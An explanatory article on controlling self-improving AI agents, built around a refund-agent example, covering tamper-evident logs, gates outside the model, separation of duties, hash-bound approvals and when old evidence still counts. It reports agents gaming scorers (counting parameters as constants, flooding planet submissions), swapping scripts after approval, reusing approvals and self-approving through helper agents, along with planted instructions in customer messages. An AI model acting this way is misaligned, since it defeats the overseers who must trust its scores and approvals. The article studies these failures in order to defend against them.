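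Erasure also destroys evidence. After a redaction, a reviewer may still see that trial 35 failed but be unable to find out why. The agent should therefore have no influence over what is erased or when. Collecting less data reduces the problem, and Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields needed to check the claim.

Mistakes in an append-only log are corrected by adding new entries, as in accounting. Suppose entry 12 lists trial 12 as correct, and a customer's complaint later proves that it was wrong. The shop adds entry 41, which refers to entry 12, gives the right result, and identifies the complaint and the person who made the correction. Anyone totalling the results then uses the corrected value, while reviewers can still see what the shop believed when it approved the $500 limit.

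If the agent is allowed to add corrections, it can mark its 9 failures as successes without deleting anything. The chain will still pass verification, the count will still match the anchor, and a program that uses the latest value for each trial will count 40 successes in 40 runs. Corrections to evidence records therefore need the same protection as the records. The agent can report that an entry looks wrong, but somebody else, or a program the agent can't alter, has to check the claim and write the correction.

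## How can an agent use its records without treating them as instructions?

An agent can safely read its records if code outside the model checks its actions against limits that no record can change. Asking the model to keep information and instructions apart is less reliable, because both reach it as text. The agent still has to learn from its records, so it should have a procedure, called promotion, that checks the evidence for a lesson from past runs before turning it into an instruction.

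### Why a log line can work as a rule

Suppose the refund agent's trials ran with the $500 limit, and the harness logged "the limit is now $500" before the first one. The shop later rejects the proposal. A week later, the agent gets a claim for $300, searches the log for similar cases and finds that line. Its instruction file still gives the limit as $100, but the model receives both statements in one text, and the log line looks more recent. The agent may pay without asking anybody, even though every log entry is true and nobody has tampered with the log.

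An ordinary program avoids this mistake by keeping the limit in a variable, which the log can't change unless a programmer has written code to copy an entry into it. A language model has no such division. Xi (2026) makes this point in *Persona—Execution Separation* about an agent's persona (its tone, self-description and general instructions) and the instructions that control its work. Both are text in the prompt, so nothing reliably marks an edit as affecting only one of them. The same is true of log entries once the harness copies them into the prompt.

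A developer can put a heading such as "past events, for information only" above the log, which probably helps. But the heading is also just text, and a later line in the log can contradict it.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, distinguishes permission to store an item from "activation authority", the item's right to influence a later decision or action. In these terms, the shop can let the agent keep and read the log line but give the line no authority over payments. Something other than the model then has to enforce that restriction.

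### A gate outside the model's context

Xi argues that if people are to edit an agent's persona freely while its actions stay accountable, the system needs three things:

- **Typed changes:** each edit carries a label for what it changes, such as the agent's tone or the refund limit.
- **An external gate:** code outside the model's context applies a different rule to each type, so text in the prompt cannot override it.
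- **A stable audit anchor:** log entries refer to an identity that stays the same when the persona changes.

Xi describes a pilot system for financial firms along these lines. One part handles the conversation and persona, and it can start the fixed procedures in the other part only by sending a structured request. In such a system, the refund agent could request a $300 refund on order 118, but the procedure would enforce the $100 limit and stop for human review. The log line might change what the agent requests, but it would not change the limit.

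Code enforces the separation, the approvals and the logging. The model still decides what to request, what to write in free-text fields and when it has gathered enough material. One model had trouble with the last decision and kept repeating its searches until it hit the step limit in all four runs that had no technical fault.

Xi also tested the separation on simplified coding agents, using five models. Changing the persona left the sequence of steps unchanged in 25 of 25 rounds. Xi calls this a check of the construction, since the persona text could not affect the steps. When Xi connected the persona to the steps and added an instruction to skip the test step, the sequence changed in 25 of 25 rounds. The first result was therefore due to the missing connection, not to a program that ignores all its input.

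An older build of the financial system kept the persona out of its procedures only because nobody had connected the two. A later developer could have connected them without realising that it mattered, so the separation needs to be a written rule, with a test to check it. The gate needs testing too, because Xi found that two simultaneous submissions of the same approval could both succeed, and fixed the fault.

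In the financial system, the checks took about 40 to 70 milliseconds per task, or roughly 0.1% of the running time, excluding the wait for a person's approval. The system is a pilot run by its own developers, and Xi did not compare it with a well-protected agent that keeps everything on one side. The timing figures are therefore better supported than the claim that this arrangement adds the least overhead.

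### Evidence that grants no permission

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, applies a similar idea to every operation. Agent libOS is a layer of software between the model and its tools. Before the refund agent could pay $300, this layer would ask:

1. Does the running agent hold a permission that covers this payment?
2. Does the current task allow it?
3. Has a fixed policy or a person approved it?
4. Is there enough budget left?

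Every answer must be yes, and none of them can come from a log entry. Even if the log correctly shows that a manager approved a similar refund last week, this refund needs its own approval. The system links each action to the request, permission and approval behind it so that a reviewer can reconstruct what happened, but these links are only evidence and do not authorize any action.

The layer also gives each piece of data an integrity label based on how much the system trusts its source. When the agent combines several items, the result gets the lowest of their labels. An operation such as writing a file can require a minimum level. If the agent drafts a refund rule partly from a customer's message, the draft keeps the message's low label however the agent rewords it, and the layer can block the agent from writing it to the rules file. The model cannot raise the label itself. The method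 is blunt because the low label stays even if the customer's message made no difference to the draft.

A missing record can also mislead an agent. If the program crashes just after sending a payment, the log may show the intention to pay but no result. An agent that takes the gap as a reason to try again could pay twice. Agent libOS marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't repeat the call automatically. It can later resolve the outcome if the payment provider can confirm what happened and the developers have written code to ask it.

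Zhang does not claim to stop text from changing the model's plans. Code restricts what the agent can do, but the model still chooses among the permitted actions, so the line about the $500 limit could lead the agent to tell a customer something false or pay a bad claim for $90.

In 33 scripted tasks, the full system recorded 119 effects, none of them unauthorised, and blocked nothing that the tasks allowed. A simpler wrapper that only asked for confirmation let through 20 unauthorised effects out of 64. No model chose the actions in these tests, and Zhang deliberately made the comparison systems simple. Zhang also ran one real model 12 times on four kinds of task, two of which contained misleading instructions planted in the material. All 12 runs were safe and achieved their goals. This is encouraging, but if the runs were independent, the failure rate could still be as high as about 22%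 at 95% confidence.

### Skills that stay fixed during a session

The refund agent could also get around its limit by editing the skill that contains the limit. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes that nobody can change the loaded version of a skill until the session ends. If the agent tries to edit the file, directly or through another program, the attempt goes to a gate that can refer it to a person for a decision. The log records the decision and the hashes of the skill before and after the edit, even if the edit is rejected. An approved edit produces a new skill, which must be verified before the next session can use it.

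Under this rule, the agent cannot use an old log line to raise a customer's limit while it is handling that customer's claim. A reviewer could also see from the refused attempts which limits the agent keeps trying to change.

Each skill has one of four verification levels, from unverified to formally proved, and the level cannot rise during a session. Metere prefers fixed levels to a continuous trust score because an agent might use arguments to raise a score gradually.

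A skill is text, so the model may ignore it even if the agent cannot edit it. Metere's design therefore also needs code that compares every call with a signed list of what the skill may do. If the list allows payments up to $100, a $300 payment does not go through automatically, whatever the model has read.

Metere's published tests cover a different part of the design, a check that compares the approved actions in the log with the changes in a set of files. In 27,000 simulated runs, the check caught every planted fault and raised no false alarms. It detects these kinds of faults by definition, so the result mainly shows that the code works as written. None of the reported tests includes an attempt to edit a loaded skill. Metere works for Enclawed, whose software is the reference implementation, so an independent test would be useful.

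The check also compares only the type of action and its target. If a person approves an edit raising the limit to $200 and the agent writes $2,000, the action and the file both match. The hashes that Metere requires for skill edits would expose the difference if somebody compared them with the approved text.

### From a run to a skill

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memory to Skills*, describe a system called MSCE that turns records into skills in stages. Suppose the refund agent has found that checking the warehouse's records before writing to the customer saves time. The lesson would become a skill as follows:

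1. The system saves each step of a run with the situation, the action, the result and the agent's own reflection on it.
2. When the claim closes, the system scores the run from an automatic check or the customer's feedback, and uses this score to give each step a value.
3. It groups similar high-value steps. It writes a lesson only once a group contains evidence from a minimum number of separate episodes.
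4. The lesson states when it applies, what to do, how to check the result and where it stops applying. It also links to the supporting traces.
5. The system compares the average value of steps linked to the lesson with that of other steps. The difference must exceed a threshold, and recent evidence must fit the lesson without a major rewrite.
6. A language model drafts a skill from both the supporting evidence and the counter-evidence. Successes supply the procedure, and failures narrow its boundary and add warnings.
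7. Ordinary code rejects the draft if it cites traces from outside the collected evidence or lists tools that those traces never used. Two further tests look for unsupported commands and departures from the evidence.

The counter-evidence matters a great deal here. Suppose that the 9 failures in the refund agent's 40 trials all involved items returned with parts missing. A skill drawn from all 40 could exclude such items, but one drawn from the 31 successes would have no reason to. MSCE also tracks each skill's reliability once it is in use, as

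(successes + 1) / (uses + 2).

If the 40 runs were uses of the skill, its reliability would be 32/42, or 76%. Without the failures, it would be 32/33, or 97%. Losing the records of failures would therefore make the skill too broad and its reliability rating too high.

The agent's own account has some influence on what counts as evidence. If R is the score for the whole run, the last step gets the value R. Each earlier step gets

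Vₜ = αₜR + (1 − αₜ)γVₜ₊₁,

where γ is a fixed discount below 1. A language model sets αₜ, between 0 and 1, according to how accurate and informative it finds the agent's reflection on that step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the second-to-last step gets between 0.9 and 1, so the reflection hardly matters. Twenty steps before the end, the value could be anywhere between about 0.12 and 1. In a long run, well-written reflections could therefore decide which early steps support a lesson. They cannot rescue a run that scores 0, because every step then gets 0.

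Code enforces the thresholds, the citations and the list of tools. Language models grade the reflections, write the lessons and skills, and can also convert a customer's comments into the score R. Code can check that a cited trace exists more easily than it can check that the trace justifies the procedure.

On a set of software repair tasks, MSCE solved 53.85%, compared with 42.31% when it kept its lessons but could not turn them into skills. These percentages are consistent with 14 and 11 tasks out of 26. In three of the five subject areas, a version that put all past experience into a single pool did worse than an agent with no lasting memory. This suggests that raw records can hurt performance, although the pooled version also lacked several other parts of MSCE.

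The main experiments did not remove the evidence checks or the counter-evidence, so they do not show how much either contributed. They also measured task success, not how many bad lessons the gate let through.

### When intact evidence misleads

MSCE's rule about separate episodes prevents one lucky run from becoming a lesson, but ten traces can still all depend on the same faulty warehouse scanner. Similarly, if the agent summarises one run in three notes, a poorly designed gate could count them as three pieces of support. A gate should therefore count independent sources, which requires knowing where each record came from.

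Evidence can also favour a lesson because of the cases in which the agent chose to apply it. Suppose the agent checked the warehouse first only on simple claims, where steps average a value of 0.9, and used its old method on difficult ones, where they average 0.6. MSCE would calculate a gain of roughly 0.3 even if the order of the steps made no difference. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is a heuristic and does not show what caused the success. Assigning the method at random, or trying both methods on copies of the same claims, would give better evidence.

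A lesson can be useful even when the agent has no right to adopt it. For example, customers would probably give high scores to an agent that paid every $300 claim immediately. Chen and colleagues call this principle "Utility Does Not Authorize Promotion", and their model of a self-improving agent separates the estimate of a change's usefulness from the condition for authorising it. They add that passing the authorisation check shows only that a change meets the requirements somebody remembered to include. Experience from benign tasks can also cause problems, and the survey cites work in which it made web-using and physically embodied agents less safe.

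Finally, somebody may have planted the evidence. A customer's message belongs in the log, but the customer may have written it so that the agent mistakes a claim in it for past experience. A hash chain cannot detect this. Requiring several episodes to support a lesson makes the attack harder, though a patient attacker can send several messages. Labels like those in Agent libOS are a useful second defence, because a lesson drawn from customers' messages would keep their low-integrity label. The gate could then require support from a source that customers do not write, such as the warehouse's records.

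### What to record when a lesson becomes a rule

A finished rule often gives no sign of where it came from. Chen and colleagues recommend identifying the exact step at which an item's role changed, for example from evidence to instruction. They also warn that repeated choices can gradually shift the origin, scope and authority of later candidates, and how much negative evidence they carry. A promotion record based on these concerns might look like this for the $500 limit:

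| What to record | Invented entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Change of role | A lesson from the trials becomes a rule in the instruction file |
| Origin | All 40 trial runs, with the agent version and the source of each claim |
| Scope | Complete items that the warehouse has received |
| Authority | May pay up to $500 without a person, but may not change other rules |
| Negative evidence | 9 failures, all involving missing parts |
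| Reversal | The previous rule, and every later skill that relies on the new one |

The record should be separate from the agent's ordinary requests for work. In Xi's financial system, promoting an item means copying it into the organisation's shared store. Each promotion has its own type of order, which always starts as awaiting approval. Once the order is approved, the system copies the item and notes its source. Xi's team considered reusing the form one agent uses to ask another to do a job, but rejected it because such a request only returns a result, while a promotion creates something that others will keep using.

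The entry on reversal is easy to leave out, and Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing what an agent has built from a bad record. If the shop discovers that one of the 40 claims was planted, deleting that record will not remove the rule or any skill the agent has since derived from the rule. The shop can find the rule and those skills quickly only if each promotion still links to its evidence.

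## Who should propose, test and approve a change?

An agent can propose changes to its own rules, but a program or person outside its control should test them, decide on them and keep the record. Accountants separated duties this way long before computers. The refund agent may well be the first to notice that the $100 limit delays honest customers, but it should not evaluate its own trials or approve the $500 limit.

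### From the accounts office to the computer

In a typical accounts office, one clerk orders goods, another confirms that they arrived, and a third pays the supplier. A clerk who invents an order gets no money for it unless a colleague falsely confirms the delivery. This also catches honest mistakes, because each clerk compares the paperwork with something the previous one didn't control.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a related principle for computers called separation of privilege, which Shostack quotes in full in *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys. When they do, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise the information. This protection against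 accidents matters just as much for agents.

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson turned the accountants' practice into rules for software. They argued that military systems mainly protect secrets, while a business mainly needs its records to be correct. Applied to the shop, the central rules of the Clark-Wilson model are:

- Only certified procedures, meaning programs that somebody has checked, may change the shop's accounts.
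- The system keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which records, and somebody checks that the list separates duties.
- Every procedure writes enough to an append-only log for a reviewer to reconstruct what it did.
- The person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

The paper prompted a workshop that October, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* lists its predecessor, the US National Bureau of Standards, among the sponsors. A system can separate duties without satisfying the rules. Nash and Poland described a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that did this sensibly. They also discussed dynamic separation of duty, where what someone may do depends on what they have already done. For example, a model that proposed a refund rule could still review another agent's delivery rule, as long as the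 system records who proposed each one.

A self-modifying agent is harder to certify than a payment program that can be checked once a year. If the agent rewrites its refund procedure every night, it needs a new certification every night. Most of the designs below therefore automate at least part of the approval.

As Jing notes, NIST's current catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers separation of duties in control AC-5 and the protection of audit information from unauthorised changes and deletion in AU-9. A shop needs both, because if a manager approves every rule but the agent can delete the log, nobody can check later what evidence the manager relied on.

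### Five roles for one refund rule

The table divides the work on the $500 limit among five roles. The executor is the program that runs the trials and later installs the rule.

| Role | Who holds it in the shop | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | The refund agent | Its current rules, past log entries and the results of its practice trials | A draft rule and the reasons for it |
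| Executor | A harness program that the agent can't edit | The draft, the test claims and the approval | Log entries for each run, and the live rule if there is an approval |
| Evaluator | A separate scoring program | The results of the runs and the correct answers | Scores |
| Approver | The manager, or a fixed program | The draft, the log and the scores | An approval or a refusal |
| Auditor | The accountant | Everything above, plus the bank statement | A report of what doesn't match |

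The proposer can read its history but not the correct answers to the test claims, because it could use those answers to write a rule that fits only those claims. The auditor has the most read access but the least write access, because correcting the log directly would destroy the evidence of the error.

The shop needs separate permissions, but it doesn't need five people or five models. Two programs called "tester" and "approver" count as one party for this purpose if they both run under the refund agent's account and can access the same files.

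### Which roles are dangerous to combine?

Developers often have the same agent propose and evaluate a change, because an agent that has just written a rule can easily write the test for it. The Atari experiments showed how misleading the resulting scores can be.

An agent that can both propose and approve a change doesn't need evidence to make it. It can put the $500 limit into force after 9 failures in 40 trials, and even a complete log only helps if somebody reads it afterwards. Separate agents don't necessarily prevent this, since Jing cites an industry analysis warning that agents can approve their own requests by routing them through one another. If the refund agent can start a helper, tell it what to look for and then use its approval, the refund agent is still approving its own change.

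If the agent is both proposer and executor, it can install something other than what the manager approved, such as a limit of $5,000. Tying the approval to the exact contents of the file prevents this if the executor checks that they match. The executor also writes the log of the trials, so an agent that could edit the executor could do what agent 114 did to its log markers.

The auditor should be separate from everyone whose work it checks. A payment program that failed to log a refund would not detect the omission by auditing its own log. A manager who approved the $500 limit has a reason to overlook the complaints that followed.

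Combining the evaluator and the approver is often reasonable. If the rule is to accept any change that gets at least 39 of 40 hidden claims right, approval takes no further judgement. SEAL works in much this way. The drawback is that if a faulty test passes a bad change, the change takes effect without another check. The shop has good reason to have a person also approve any change that lets the agent pay out more money.

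### Three designs for self-improving agents

Three recent designs differ in who proposes, tests and approves a change: *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs* (Huang and Huang, 2025), *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) and *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026).

| Design | Who proposes a change | Who tests it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement | A program that extracts skills from successful runs | A verifier that replays each skill | The same verifier, using set criteria |
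| Infinity Machine | An agent that edits prompts, tools and procedures | A kernel that the agent can't write to | The kernel, or a person if the gain is unusually large |
| L3M (shared instructions) | A parent agent | The parent, using logs it can't alter | A person |

Huang and Huang's "Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement" builds each new skill from part of a successful run. A compiler turns that part into a general procedure and specifies what must be true before and after it. For a refund, the warehouse must have the item beforehand, and the payment must equal the purchase price afterwards. A verifier replays the skill on held-out tasks and on deliberately altered ones, and checks both conditions. A skill that passes joins a graph that records which skills can follow which.

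The verifier also saves the evidence for its decision, including tool calls, test results, hashes and its own version number, so somebody else can repeat the test later or run it again when the underlying model changes. The verifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's explanation of why the skill worked, but the stated conditions must be right. Huang and Huang point out that weak conditions let bad skills through and strict ones keep useful skills out. The same evidence also determines the agent's training rewards, so a fault in the verifier could both promote a bad skill and train the agent to produce more like it.

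All of this assumes that the agent can't write to the verifier or its stored evidence. Huang and Huang acknowledge that the audit would be ineffective otherwise. They provide a small prototype and a plan for evaluating the design, but no measurements. The prototype puts every component in one file, so it illustrates the order of the steps better than the isolation between components.

**Infinity Machine.** Ganesan built a research agent with that isolation and ran it on real problems. Its "genome" contains whatever the agent may change, such as its prompts, tools, skills and the procedure for improving them. Its "kernel" contains whatever would let the agent change its own grade, including the scoring programs, the hidden data, the budget and the archive of past versions. Agents work in sandboxes that don't contain the kernel's files. The kernel records their tool calls and scores their solutions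 in a separate sandbox, without relying on their reports of what they did.

An edit to the genome has to pass four checks:

1. It changes at most 12 files, all of them in the genome.
2. The score does not fall by more than 0.03 on either the familiar tasks or the held-out ones.
3. The new version costs at most 1.5 times as much to run.
4. If the score rises by more than 0.3, a person reviews the edit before it takes effect.

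The last check sensibly treats a very large gain as a possible fault in the test. Like SEAL's allowance, the second check could let a series of small losses add up.

So far the gate has evaluated only one edit written by the system, a set of four lessons drawn from earlier runs. The edit raised the score from 0.927 to 0.944 on familiar tasks and left it at 1.000 on held-out tasks, but the cost doubled, so the kernel rejected the edit. Ganesan says there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself. One decision is also very little evidence of how well the gate would catch a harmful edit.

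There is much more evidence about the scoring of research solutions. Of 104 recorded runs, 39 scored higher than the solution they started from, but in 8 of those, some or all of the gain came from a fault in the scorer that Ganesan later fixed. One task was to build the smallest possible neural network that can add ten-digit numbers. Within 2.5 minutes, an agent had a network with five parameters that was scored as having one, because the agent had rewritten the other four as constants, which the scorer didn't count. In a search for planets, an agent noted that some categories of finding had no limit on credit, then submitted 240 single dips in starlight as possible planets.

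Ganesan counts four such incidents, and two of the verifiers remained exploitable for a full iteration. The agents only had to find answers that an intact scorer marked too generously. This didn't require access to the kernel, and a separate sandbox can't prevent it. Ganesan saw no attempts to read hidden data or escape a sandbox, but did not search the records systematically for them.

In two of the four incidents, the agents had described the loophole in their own reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. The kernel rightly excludes an agent's account from the score calculation, but a person who reviews the score should still read the account, because it may explain how the agent got that score.

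**L3M.** Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon designed L3M for trees of agents, in which each agent can start others beneath it. The harness writes every agent's log. A parent can read the logs of all its descendants but can't alter them. Agents that do the same job start from a shared set of instructions, called a persona. Each agent may edit its own copy, but only a person can publish a new shared version.

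In the shop, a supervising agent might read the logs of several refund agents, find that most errors involve missing parts, and draft a better rule. The owner would read the changes and publish them, and the refund agents could then fetch the new version.

A refund agent could still delete the $100 limit from its own copy. L3M therefore restricts each agent's actions through a grant, a record separate from its instructions that lists the files, tools and network addresses it may use. The harness checks the agent's actions against this grant. An agent can't widen its own grant or start a helper with a wider one. Computer-checked proofs by Eisenach and colleagues establish several such properties, but they cover only individual checks in the code. The claim that these checks combine into a secure system rests on argument and testing.

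One weakness is that the parent both drafts the new instructions and summarises the logs that support them. The log entries are reliable, but the parent chooses which ones the owner hears about and could unintentionally leave out unfavourable ones. A summary from a program that the parent didn't write would serve the owner better. Eisenach and colleagues ask for this independence when agents work on L3M's own code, but not in their example of shared instructions. They report no measured gain from improving agents in this way.

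L3M also shows how to save a person's time. A second model, which has no tools, reviews risky actions and exchanges arguments with the agent that proposed them. A person decides only if the two models still disagree, which happened for 2.4% of the reviewed commands in tests on 37 command-line tasks. That figure doesn't count any cases where the models agreed on something harmful.

### Jing's test of separated roles

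Jing's system, whose log appeared earlier, puts four roles between an agent and the operating system. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person for approval. An executor runs only what the gate has passed, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The gate is ordinary code with a file of 17 rules, and the agent can't write to it.

Jing tested this on 313 cases, which included harmless tasks, dangerous commands, attempts to get around the gate and deliberate faults. The main measure covers 117 of the attempts to get around the gate, 98.3% of which succeeded when there was no protection. Separating the roles reduced this to 30.8%, and adding an operating-system sandbox reduced it to 7.7%, or 9 of the 117. The sandbox therefore stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that succeeded without it. An organization that separated the roles but left the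 agent with broad access to the computer would miss much of the benefit.

The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When Jing ran the relevant attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is partly a coincidence, because the model had predicted none of those 5. More convincing evidence comes from 88 attacks that Jing ran both with and without the real sandbox. The sandbox stopped 45 that otherwise went through, and none went through only with the sandbox.

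The full system also refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%). With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. The policy gate refused none of the tasks. The refusals happened because the sandbox blocked work in some folders where the gate allowed it. Better configuration might remove many of these refusals without weakening the separation.

For these figures, Jing pessimistically counted an action as approved whenever the gate required a person's approval, as if the agent had answered the request itself. The test therefore doesn't measure what a careful human approver would add. It also covers single actions, such as deleting a file, and not the quality of a new rule. Separating the roles can stop the refund agent from installing an unapproved rule, but someone still has to judge whether the $500 limit is a good idea.

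Jing also tested three language models without a gate, instructing them to ask for approval before doing anything dangerous. In a separate sample of 150 cases, they allowed 78.1% of the plainly dangerous operations. When Jing repeated each case five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only about 50% to 70% of cases, depending on the model. Such a model makes a poor sole approver, because an agent that is refused could ask again and might get a different answer.

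Jing found four faults in the system itself, all by running it rather than by reviewing the design. One fault made part of the gate crash, and the system treated each crash as a refusal, so the gate looked stricter even though that part no longer worked. An approver therefore needs its own tests, including both changes it should accept and changes it should refuse.

### Who may change the evaluator and the approver?

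Evaluators need changes too, for example when the shop's returns policy changes or the refund agent finds a test claim with the wrong answer. If the agent could make the correction itself, it would again be marking its own work. Eisenach and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in L3M. The build fails if a change breaks a proved safety property, but not if the change weakens the statement of that property, because there is then less to prove. They conclude that somebody other than the improving agent must hold the specification and the evaluation criteria.

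Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary describes two ways to control such changes. Under "self control", each permission specifies who may change it. Under "hierarchical control", each permission is controlled by another, which forms a tree. A tree suits the refund agent better. The agent can report a faulty test claim and supply the documents, the accountant can confirm the error and correct the test, and only the owner can change who holds these roles. The Clark-Wilson rule that nobody may run a procedure they certified would stop the accountant from correcting a test and then using it to pass their own rule.

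The owner should settle a new pass mark before seeing the results it will apply to. If the shop lowers the mark from 39 to 35 while a rule with 36 correct answers is waiting for approval, nobody can tell whether the mark was wrong or the rule was bad. If the test claims change, the current and proposed rules both need new scores, because scores from different tests aren't comparable. Storing the verifier's version with each result, as Huang and Huang do, makes it easy to find the scores that need replacing. This is all harder if the evaluator evolves along with the agent.

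A person doesn't necessarily have to approve every new evaluator. Ganesan normally requires it, but the Infinity Machine also has an autonomous mode in which an agent writes the evaluator for a new research problem and three checks replace the person:

1. The kernel runs the evaluator on examples with known results, including some that it must reject.
2. A different agent tries to construct invalid solutions that the evaluator accepts, and the kernel tests each one.
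3. After the search, another agent, which has never seen the evaluator, writes its own checker for the final result, and the kernel compares the two.

In three complete runs, these checks caught one task based on an outdated record, which could have led to a false claim of discovery. They missed an evaluator that gave better solutions lower scores. The checks had established that the evaluator recognised valid solutions, but not that it ranked them correctly. A refund evaluator could likewise mark each claim accurately but give the highest total to the agent with the most errors. Comparing the scores of two agents of known quality would reveal this fault at once, and Ganesan plans to add a check that better solutions score higher.

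People make this mistake too. Ganesan reversed the score on a chip-design task, but noticed before any agent started work. Ganesan also chose most of the problems, wrote their evaluators, repaired the kernel and verified the results, and calls some of these manual changes decisive. The kernel kept the agents from controlling their own grades, but nobody else checked Ganesan's changes to the kernel. The shop owner is in the same position. The log should therefore include the owner's changes to tests, pass marks and permissions, and the accountant could confirm each one before it takes effect. This would take little time, because such changes should be much rarer than changes to the agent's rules.

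## What exactly does an approval cover, and when does it lapse?

An approval should cover one exact version of a rule, permit one installation of it, and last only while the evidence behind it still applies. Suppose the manager answers "yes" to a message about "the new refund rule". The draft has a $500 limit when she reads it, but the agent could change the limit to $5,000 before the executor installs the rule. If the shop later withdraws the rule, the agent might use the same "yes" to bring it back. Or the shop might start selling second-hand phones, which nobody considered during the trials. It isn't clear whether her answer covers any of these cases.

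### Tying the approval to the file

The executor can fix what the manager approved in four steps:

1. It copies the draft to a place where the agent can't write, and computes the copy's hash.
2. The manager reads that copy. Her approval record contains the hash and names the version that the draft will replace.
3. Just before installation, the executor hashes the copy again. It stops if the result differs from the hash in the approval.
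4. It marks the approval as used, then installs that copy.

Step 4 marks the approval as used before installing the rule, so a crash between the two can't leave the rule installed and the approval still valid. If the computer does crash there, the manager only has to approve the rule again.

One use here means one installation. The rule can then govern thousands of refunds, but if the shop withdraws it, the shop must ask again before reinstalling it. If the manager approves a single payment instead of a rule, one use means one payment.

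A hash covers only the content it is computed from. If a rule in the approved file takes its limit from a separate settings file, the agent could raise that limit without changing the hash. The hash therefore has to cover every file the rule relies on.

Jing, whose four-role system appeared in the previous section, found by testing that approvals needed both protections. The first version hashed only the request, such as "run this script", and not the script itself. An agent could therefore get approval, swap the script and run the new one. In live tests of seven such swaps, two deleted a decoy file. After Jing tied approvals to the script's exact bytes, none of the seven ran. In the larger benchmark, having the executor check those bytes raised the number of blocked attacks on approvals from 19 to 28 out of 31 (61.3% to 90.3%).

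A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. Making approvals single-use raised this to 100%. The fault was easy to miss because a reused approval left an ordinary entry in the log, and only a test that replayed an old approval revealed it. In the corrected system, the executor itself records each use, so a failure in another program can't make the approval valid again. The tests covered few cases and ran on only one computer, so they show that the faults existed but not how often real agents would exploit them.

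### A substitution that the audit missed

A system can store an approval correctly and still apply it to the wrong thing. Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, found this fault in a payment system that had passed all of its own checks. Janus writes the proposal, the answer and the decision to a signed hash chain before it lets a payment go ahead. An auditor can later recompute every decision from the log. In a deliberate test, the following happened:

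1. The agent proposed a payment of 100, and Janus asked for approval.
2. The answer was yes, with the reason "ok for 100".
3. The agent changed the amount to 1,000,000.
4. Janus counted the approval and passed the payment.

Janus had linked the approval to the agent's attempt at the task, not to the amount. The audit recomputed each decision from the facts stored with it. Under the system's rules, an approval for this attempt was enough, so the audit confirmed the result. It never compared the amount in the question with the amount in the decision. The hash chain didn't help, because every entry was genuine.

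A restart could cause the same error. Janus kept the proposal in memory, so after a restart it applied the approval to whatever amount the agent sent next.

Janus now stores the proposal with the question and rejects a decision about anything else. Arslan then learned of five ways around this fix. In one, the agent obtained approval for a proposal that contained no facts and filled them in afterwards. In another, an answer counted even though it was logged before the question was asked. An external review later showed that the agent could answer a question meant for a person, using its own name and key. Arslan has since closed these gaps, but they show that tying an approval to a proposal also requires checking what the proposal contained, when the answer was logged and who gave it. Banking has long had the same basic requirement. Under EU payment rules, changing the amount or the payee invalidates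 the customer's authentication code.

Another fault was that Janus had sent payment proposals to its validators, the programs that accept or refuse proposals, without including the amounts. The two validators in the example application approved everything. A manager who sees only "refund rule, version 7" can't judge the change much better. She needs to see the old text, the new text and the trial results.

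Even an approval tied to the right proposal is of little use if the proposal misdescribes the case. Arslan tested Janus on 50 invented loan applications with a limit of 5,000 euros. In one test, a stand-in replaced the model that judged applications and approved every one. Of the 44 applications with a usable amount, a fixed check refused the 20 that declared more than the limit, and Janus paid the other 24. Four of those 24 declared an amount that their text did not support. One asked for 40,000 euros but included an instruction that led a model to record 4,000.

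### When does old evidence still count?

The $500 rule keeps the same hash if the shop opens a branch abroad, but the trials may reveal little about refunds there. *SCAFFOLD* (Cho and Gupta, 2026) proposes treating permission to reuse a skill as a claim that lapses when its support fails. The claim names one version of the skill, the setting and what the skill may do there. It also lists the evidence, the assumptions and any defeaters, which are findings that would cancel the claim.

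Let e be a piece of evidence from an old setting c₁, and φ the claim that it supported. R(e, φ) is the set of premises on which this support depends, such as "the returns policy is the same". The evidence carries over to a new setting c₂ if and only if

Support(e, φ | A) holds, and Pres(r, c₁, c₂) = true for every premise r in R(e, φ).

The first part means that e was originally relevant to φ, given the assumptions A. The second means that every premise still holds in the new setting. Pres can be true, false or unknown, and a single unknown stops the evidence from carrying over.

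Cho and Gupta also use refunds as an example. Their skill passed its tests for refunds of up to $100 in a region that didn't require a supervisor's approval. Somebody now wants to use it for a $150 refund in a region that does.

| Earlier evidence | Does it carry over? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The payment service accepts the skill's requests | Yes, if the service works as before | Keep it, but only for this claim |
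| Refunds up to $100 follow the policy | No, the amount is now $150 | Check the new amount |
| The refund needs no supervisor | No, the new region requires one | Get the approval |
| An earlier refund settled correctly | Unknown in the new region | Check the outcome again if necessary |

Cho and Gupta still consider a relevant failure as a possible defeater, even if the test no longer counts in the skill's favour. Otherwise the shop could dismiss its 9 failures by declaring that they came from another setting. Cho and Gupta's final rule blocks the use if a firm prohibition applies. It allows the use if the evidence meets every requirement and no serious uncertainty remains. Anything else goes to further testing or review.

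The weak point is that the list of premises can be incomplete. In one of the paper's counterexamples, a backup program passes a test that the backup file exists and has the right checksum. A database upgrade then changes how the data is stored. Both recorded premises still hold, so the evidence carries over, but nobody can restore the backup. The test had never included restoring a backup, and the list of premises did not mention restoration.

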